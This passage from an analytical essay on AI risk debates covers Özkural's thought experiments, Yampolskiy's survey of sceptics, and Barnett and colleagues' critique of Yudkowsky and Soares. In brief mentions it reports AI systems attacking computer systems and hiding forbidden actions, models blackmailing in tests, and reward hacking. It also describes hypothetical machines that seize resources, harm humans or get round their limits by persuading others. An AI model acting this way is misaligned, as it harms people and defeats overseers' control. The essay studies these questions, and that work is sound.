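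The evidence was still mixed at the end of 2026. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentioned that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that were off limits. Trying to hide an action suggests that the system had some grasp of the rule it was breaking. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to check why they behaved well.

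Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, judged most current models to be fairly well aligned in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he published as evhub (2025). If asked to choose between the extrapolated values of Claude 3 Opus and those of a typical human, he would probably pick Claude's, but he remained very worried about future models.

### Four goals for a superhuman machine

Özkural's thought experiments are hard to reconcile with his optimism about intelligence. He wanted goals that any civilised species could accept, without a bias toward humans, so he imagined giving various meta-rules to an autonomous machine of almost unlimited ability. He planned to rank the meta-rules from benevolent to malevolent but found no clear line between the two.

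Özkural's favourite rule is to preserve life and culture and spread them through the universe. A machine with this goal might carry living things to barren planets, extend the lifespan of worlds and teach science to young civilisations. But if people threatened the Earth's biosphere, he writes, it might "decimate humans to heal the earth". Humans are only a small part of the life and culture it would be trying to protect.

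Özkural thinks maximising intelligence would be worse. He equates intelligence with accurate prediction, and a machine whose only goal was to predict better would have no regard for life. It would consume the matter and energy of the solar system and keep expanding, "like a cancer". A machine that maximised wisdom would collect true information about everything, including human pain, so Özkural imagines it torturing people to measure how much they can bear. It might also take whole star systems apart to store a digital record of them.

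A machine that maximises energy production would look for the cheapest sources, and might turn the Earth into a nuclear furnace and fossil fuel dump, killing the entire ecosystem. But the same goal could be useful in a machine with a narrower job, and Özkural suggests something like an automated ministry of energy, which would supply a civilisation with the power it needs.

None of these machines is malicious or stupid. The intelligence maximiser seizes resources because they help it predict, as Omohundro's argument implies. It would also be the most intelligent thing in the solar system, and the wisdom maximiser would presumably know every fact about ethics. If greater intelligence reliably produced better goals, these two should be the safest machines on his list.

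### Limits on what the machine may do

One of Özkural's remedies is to make the goal selfless, so that a machine built to survive would instead promote everyone's survival, and a machine built to gather wisdom would help a whole society become wise. Another is to mix goals that restrain each other, such as curiosity and the preservation of life. He thinks his favourite rule does better than the others because it already combines life with culture. But a mixture needs weights, and he doesn't explain how to set them. If the machine values knowledge a thousand times more than a human life, it will still sacrifice people for a large enough discovery.

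His simplest remedy is to limit the space, time and energy the machine may use. When it reaches a limit, it waits for a new command, which makes it semi-autonomous. If the limits are part of the problem the machine is solving, a plan that exceeds them doesn't count as a solution, so the machine gains nothing by going over. This is sensible, but it closely resembles the kill switches he calls insane, since it also makes the machine stop.

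The weakness of the energy budget is that it doesn't count energy the machine gets others to use. Sending an email that persuades someone to start up a power station takes very little energy. Özkural partly anticipates this by saying the budget needs a further rule to protect everything outside the machine's own region. A limit also has to hold in practice, and models don't always do what their developers intend. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use.

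The further rule is non-interference. Özkural gives several versions: the machine must avoid physical contact with any other agent, or physical damage to it, or any action that would shorten its life. He also proposes a "prime directive" against interfering with what other agents do. In mathematical terms, he wants the machine's actions to be probabilistically independent of the agents around it. Roughly,

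$P(\text{what you do} \mid \text{the machine does } a) = P(\text{what you do} \mid \text{the machine does } b)$

for any two actions $a$ and $b$ open to the machine.

Özkural wants semi-autonomous systems to manage irrigation and help in disasters. Such a system might run a dam when a flood is coming. If it opens the gates, the water will reach a farmhouse whose owner refuses to leave, and the owner will have a 10% chance of dying. If it keeps them shut, there is a 20% chance that the dam will break and kill 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.1 with the gates open and 200 with them shut.

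The rule against shortening anyone's life forbids opening the gates. Leaving them shut is not obviously an action, so the rule seems to allow it, and the machine lets the dam break. If leaving them shut does count as an action, the rule forbids both choices. The prime directive doesn't help either, because either choice affects how people downstream behave. To get the right answer, the machine has to weigh one person's risk against a thousand other people's, and someone has to tell it how. That brings back the problem of describing human values, which Özkural hoped to avoid with rules that don't depend on human culture.

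He admits that a machine with only the prime directive would be awkward to be around, and wants to add social instincts. The main one is attachment learning, an idea he takes from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The machine would have a particular human as its role model, like being near that person, and learn by imitation, as a child learns from a parent. Something like pride and shame would then help it learn ethical rules.

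Anthropic's experiments give this idea some indirect support. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, many of which narrate the characters' thoughts. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, which is still high, and the researchers aren't sure which features of the stories matter. Özkural's idea also faces a problem that he raises elsewhere. He says that humans in general are not good at ethics and wonders who would be fit to train such a machine.

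### How far he is from Bostrom

Özkural states in a section heading that misprogrammed agents do not pose an existential risk. A few pages later he grants that if humans share resources with an agent whose goal has no end point, there will be conflict in the long run, even if its programmers meant well. He ends by admitting that any such design is a gamble, since we can't know what a much greater intelligence would do with the rules we gave it.

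These statements are compatible if you separate the chance that such an agent will exist from the chance that it would cause a disaster if it did. The thought experiments are only about what the agent would do, and Özkural says he is ignoring how the machines became so intelligent. Suppose, using made-up figures, that he and Bostrom both think such an agent would have a 50% chance of causing a disaster. If Bostrom gives it a 40% chance of existing and Özkural gives it 0.1%, the risk is 20% for Bostrom and 0.05% for Özkural, so they could agree about what a wisdom maximiser would do and still disagree about whether to worry.

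This reading is mostly right, but it makes Özkural sound more sceptical about powerful agents than he is. He expects semi-autonomous machines more intelligent than humans in the near future, and would happily let them run cities, industries and government ministries. He thinks an agent with full autonomy, no working limits and far more power than everyone else is very unlikely. His low estimate therefore depends on his beliefs that there will be no hard takeoff and that designers can make limits work. The dam and email examples suggest that the limits are much harder to specify than he assumes.

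He sounds less confident when he turns to future work. He calls for a test of moral behaviour, but says a machine that passes may still not be safe, so engineers should also verify how it works inside. Most of his opponents would agree. Nobody could verify the leading models of 2026 in this way. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand fully how its models work, but Lindsey reported in December that the team had shifted much of its effort to research that could help with safety sooner.

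## How alignment writers received him and arguments like his

Özkural attacked Bostrom and Yudkowsky by name, but a search found no replies, either on LessWrong or from Goertzel or Alexander Kruel, a blogger who shared many of Özkural's doubts. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) surveys objections to the worry about AI. Its 140 references include work by Goertzel and Mark Waser, two critics whom Özkural cites with approval, but nothing by Özkural.

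The only direct engagement that turned up is a podcast episode of more than two and a half hours, *#034 Eray Özkural* (2020), with panelists Tim Scarfe, Keith Duggar and Yannic Kilcher. According to its description, Özkural regards the views of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the physicist Max Tegmark as a new form of luddism, and thinks they use fear to capture research budgets and want to stop people they disagree with from building AI. *Godseed* mostly attacks the argument rather than their motives.

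### Yampolskiy's answers to similar objections

Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety at the University of Louisville, sorts about 35 objections into six groups and answers most of them in a few sentences. Several resemble Özkural's: that AI can be just a tool, that harmful drives have to be programmed in, that nobody draws an AI at random from all possible minds, and that a very capable AI won't make dumb mistakes.

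Yampolskiy takes the objection about drives from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. LeCun wrote that evolution gave humans the urge to control resources, and that nobody has a reason to build it into a machine. Some people had imagined a robot that destroys everything in its path when sent for coffee. LeCun thought its engineers would have to be extremely talented to build it and extremely stupid to leave out the obvious safeguards. Yampolskiy replies in one sentence that this dismisses research showing that drives arise for economic and game-theoretic reasons, and cites Omohundro's 2008 paper. That is a fair answer to someone who thinks drives can only come from evolution. But Özkural had read the paper and doubted only that its argument covers every design, so citing it doesn't resolve his objection.

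Yampolskiy gives a better answer to the objection about random minds, which he takes from Kruel. Kruel argued that each new generation of AI has to be better than other products at understanding what people mean and doing it, or it won't survive development and the market. Yampolskiy replies that better doesn't mean perfect or even great, and that almost all existing software is of poor quality. Suppose a system fails at one task in 100, and each new version halves that rate. After seven new versions it fails at one task in 12,800, but at a billion tasks a day that is still about 78,000 failures a day. Nearly all of them would probably be harmless, though, and software companies have long managed by fixing bugs after release. So Yampolskiy also has to assume that one of the failures could be too serious to fix afterwards, which Özkural thinks is very unlikely.

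Yampolskiy also answers people who think superintelligence is almost certainly impossible. He writes that if you multiply even the tiniest probability by the infinite value of the universe, the mathematics seems to go against the sceptics. This would defeat Özkural's argument about long chains, since the expected loss would be infinite however improbable the chain was. But the calculation can't be used to distinguish a serious risk from a negligible one, because one in a trillion times infinity is infinite, and so is 20% times infinity. It can't be used to decide what to do about AI either, because building it quickly has some tiny chance of saving the universe from another disaster, which would also be worth an infinite amount.

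Yampolskiy thinks the strongest argument is that someone could build a dangerous AI on purpose. If the designer wants to cause harm, it doesn't matter whether random minds are friendly or human values are fragile, so the argument doesn't need two of the four premises that Özkural took from Goertzel. But to cause extinction, the designer would also need a machine, or a weapon made with its help, that everyone else's defences couldn't stop.

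To illustrate how professional sceptics think, Yampolskiy's survey quotes a version of the chain argument from Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society. Shermer objected that doomsday scenarios involve a long sequence of contingencies, and that a failure at any point would prevent the disaster. Yampolskiy doesn't answer him there. In a later survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call the argument incorrect because AI is already harmful and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more sophisticated. But Özkural never denied that machines can do harm, and he mentions that industrial robots have killed people. The harm AI does now doesn't show that every step to human extinction will happen. A better reply would have been that the steps may depend on one another, or that there may be several routes to disaster.

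### Wrong experts and climate change denial

Özkural has spent his career on AI, which makes him one of the "wrong experts" in Yampolskiy's scheme. Yampolskiy argues that building AI and making it safe take different skills, just as an expert on cement may not know where to put the emergency exits.

This is a reasonable point about how far to trust someone's judgement, and it applies when Özkural dismisses a hard takeoff as wildly improbable without offering a calculation. But it doesn't answer arguments that readers can check for themselves. If the cement expert says an emergency exit opens onto a brick wall, anyone can go and look. Readers can likewise check Özkural's claim that a program for classifying mushrooms has no goals beyond the right answer. Some of the disputed questions, such as how quickly a program could improve itself, are also about building AI, and Özkural's experiments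 with programs that learn from their earlier solutions are relevant experience.

Yampolskiy applies his standard unevenly. He cites open letters signed by thousands of leading practitioners as evidence of a broad consensus that AI risk matters, though many of the signatories must be wrong experts by his own definition. He also passes on advice to mention Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates when introducing the subject to the public. When sceptics say that most AI researchers aren't worried, he disputes the claim and adds that facts aren't decided by vote. That is true, but it applies equally to agreement among safety researchers, many of whom presumably chose the field because they were already worried. Yampolskiy sees part of this problem, since he suggests that juries of scientists from other fields should weigh the evidence and admits that he would benefit if AI safety research flourished.

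His comparison with climate change denial is more serious because it changes how people treat critics. He defines "AI risk denial" as dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus, a definition he borrows from Wikipedia's article on climate change denial. He argues that climate change denial delayed government action, and that AI risk denial could do the same with less time to recover. He likens a hard takeoff to the Earth warming by 100 degrees in a week instead of a few degrees over a century.

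The comparison is useful for thinking about the harm delay could do if the danger is real, but it doesn't help show that it is. Climate scientists have long temperature records and well-tested physics. Yampolskiy concedes that the evidence about superintelligence is weaker, since nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist. He therefore accepts the word "scepticism" for doubts about future machines and calls it denial to reject the risks of existing ones. By that standard Özkural is a sceptic. But Yampolskiy then recommends countering scepticism with measures that the risk researcher Seth Baum proposed for misinformation, including damage to people's reputations. He also finds it hard to see how a sharp mind could study the best literature and remain unconvinced, though Goertzel did so despite his ties to the Singularity Institute.

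Sceptics had given Yampolskiy some reason to be impatient. He lists insults from their writing, including "crypto-religious", "luddite", "mental masturbation" and "AI weenies". Özkural's phrase "AI eschatology" would fit in that list. He uses "pseudo-science" more sparingly, only for his opponents' ideas about where a singularity could start. Yampolskiy calls the sceptics smart and ethical, but he dismisses some of their arguments as too weak to be worth describing.

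### Cegłowski and the comparison with religion

Most of the arguments Yampolskiy dismisses in this way come from "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People", a talk that the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb in October 2016. Yampolskiy gives only their nicknames, such as the arguments from Einstein's Cat, Emus and My Roommate, and refers readers to two replies, one published on Christmas Eve 2016 and the other by MIRI on its website three weeks later. He also says his survey builds on Cegłowski's list of objections, among others.

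Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* summarised the talk's main points in June 2026, ten years after Cegłowski gave it. He argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity you can keep increasing, and that it doesn't always bring power. His example is that Stephen Hawking, for all his brilliance, couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier. This shows that persuasion has limits, but people get cats into carriers every day by other means, and humans decide where most pet cats live and whether they breed. We wouldn't be reassured if machines had that kind of control over us.

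Cegłowski calls the fear of AI "Religion 2.0", with its promise of immortality and a God you build yourself. Özkural uses a religious comparison too, but he shares some of those hopes. In *Godseed* he calls his imagined machines "computational deities", and he thinks brain simulation is the only practical way to achieve technological immortality. Cegłowski could therefore have put him among the believers. A belief's resemblance to religion is a reason to ask whether people hold it because it is exciting or comforting, but it doesn't make the belief false.

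Cegłowski's deeper worry is about people who reach preposterous conclusions through a long chain of abstract reasoning and feel sure of them. Özkural attacks much the same habit. Cegłowski also compared AI risk to string theory because it was "completely inaccessible to experiment". That has become less true, since by 2026 companies were testing whether their models would blackmail someone or sabotage research, although nobody could run such a test on a superintelligence.

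### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the comparison with religion more carefully in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, a company whose long-term goal is to automate all valuable work. They argue that the book's method is closer to theology than to science because it develops elaborate theories about extremely powerful beings that don't exist, and supports them with parables and long chains of reasoning. They add that it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares simply by calling them religious leaders.

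Their main complaint is that no evidence seems to count against the theory. When a chatbot threatens someone, Yudkowsky and Soares take it as a sign of alien drives, but when it is friendly, they say its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. It's possible, but you wouldn't believe it without a specific reason.

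Yudkowsky and Soares have a point, however, that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of good goals. Suppose a model is equally likely to have good or bad goals, and that after training it would sound friendly 99% of the time if its goals were good and 95% of the time if they were bad. Hearing it sound friendly once raises the probability of good goals only from 50% to 51%. But by the same reasoning, Yudkowsky and Soares should say which observations would be much more likely if the goals were good than if they were bad, and Barnett and colleagues are right to press them for testable predictions about existing systems.

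Barnett and colleagues also point out that the book's examples of alien behaviour, such as blackmail, cheating and antisemitism, are all things humans do. Anthropic later explained the blackmail as the model acting out a kind of story it had learned from, which fits this well. The essay drew a long discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where one commenter replied that a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. Another objected that this was no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Both were right. A very powerful machine with human faults could still be a disaster, but the book's claim about alien motives looks weaker.

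Commenters also took up the book's analogy with evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution selected humans for having offspring but produced creatures with many other desires, so training an AI may go wrong in a similar way. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can only change genes, which hold none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every connection in a neural network. A commenter replied that engineers don't choose those adjustments one by one, but use a simple measure of error and a standard rule for reducing it, which together would easily fit into DNA. This is a good objection to the idea that access to every connection means control over it, but it leaves out the training data, which engineers also choose and which can describe the behaviour they want in great detail.

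Another commenter denied that MIRI deserves credit for predicting how modern AI goes wrong, since researchers had seen machines exploit badly chosen rewards long before. In 1998 two researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for moving toward the target but didn't penalise it for moving away, so it rode in circles, gaining reward on one part of each lap and losing nothing on the rest. The example makes MIRI look less original, but it supports the claim that a harmless-looking goal can produce behaviour nobody wanted. Riding toward a target is a sensible goal, unlike maximising paperclips, which Özkural calls a ridiculous goal that no intelligent designer would choose.

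People on LessWrong disagree about what MIRI predicted. In *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, a reader who had spent a lot of time on MIRI's work says that relying on it would have led to bad predictions. The reader had come away picturing an AI that improves itself within days or months, before anyone has built anything comparable, and says that people now describe this as only something MIRI's model didn't rule out. The discussion also cites a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky was openly undecided about takeoff speed. If that essay represents his view, Özkural aimed much of his scorn at a scenario that Yudkowsky held less firmly than Özkural supposed.

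Barnett and colleagues expect machines to gain power gradually, which would give people time to find and fix problems. They compare an AI partway through that process to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. One commenter answered that early human species were cleverer than other animals for a long time without dominating them, until *Homo sapiens* suddenly did. Another put the chance that one being would dominate all others within ten years below 0.001%, admitted that this was a guess, and offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines.

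Even the bet was hard to arrange, because someone who expects either extinction or enormous abundance has no use for winnings afterwards. The sceptic would have to pay first and collect later. He or she assumed that stocks grow by 7.5% a year and that the other person had a 75% chance of repaying, and calculated that the repayment after nine years would have to be at least 2.56 times the stake. They discussed terms for some time but didn't agree on any.

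Much of the discussion was instead about financial motives and tone. One commenter found it hard to read the essay in good faith because its writers run a company that speeds up AI. Another replied that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year, so the same suspicion could apply to him. That commenter also blamed the angry tone of the debate on Yudkowsky's contempt for people who disagree with him, and regretted that only one person had so far discussed the essay's substance.

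Barnett joined the discussion to say that he had formed his main views before he could profit much from them, and had argued for them publicly since at least 2023. Yudkowsky also joined, and described a gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his salary, that was partly meant to leave him free to change his mind. He added that he had already changed MIRI's mission twice, in 2001 and in the early 2020s. Both accounts may be accurate, but people can be wrong about AI for reasons unrelated to money.
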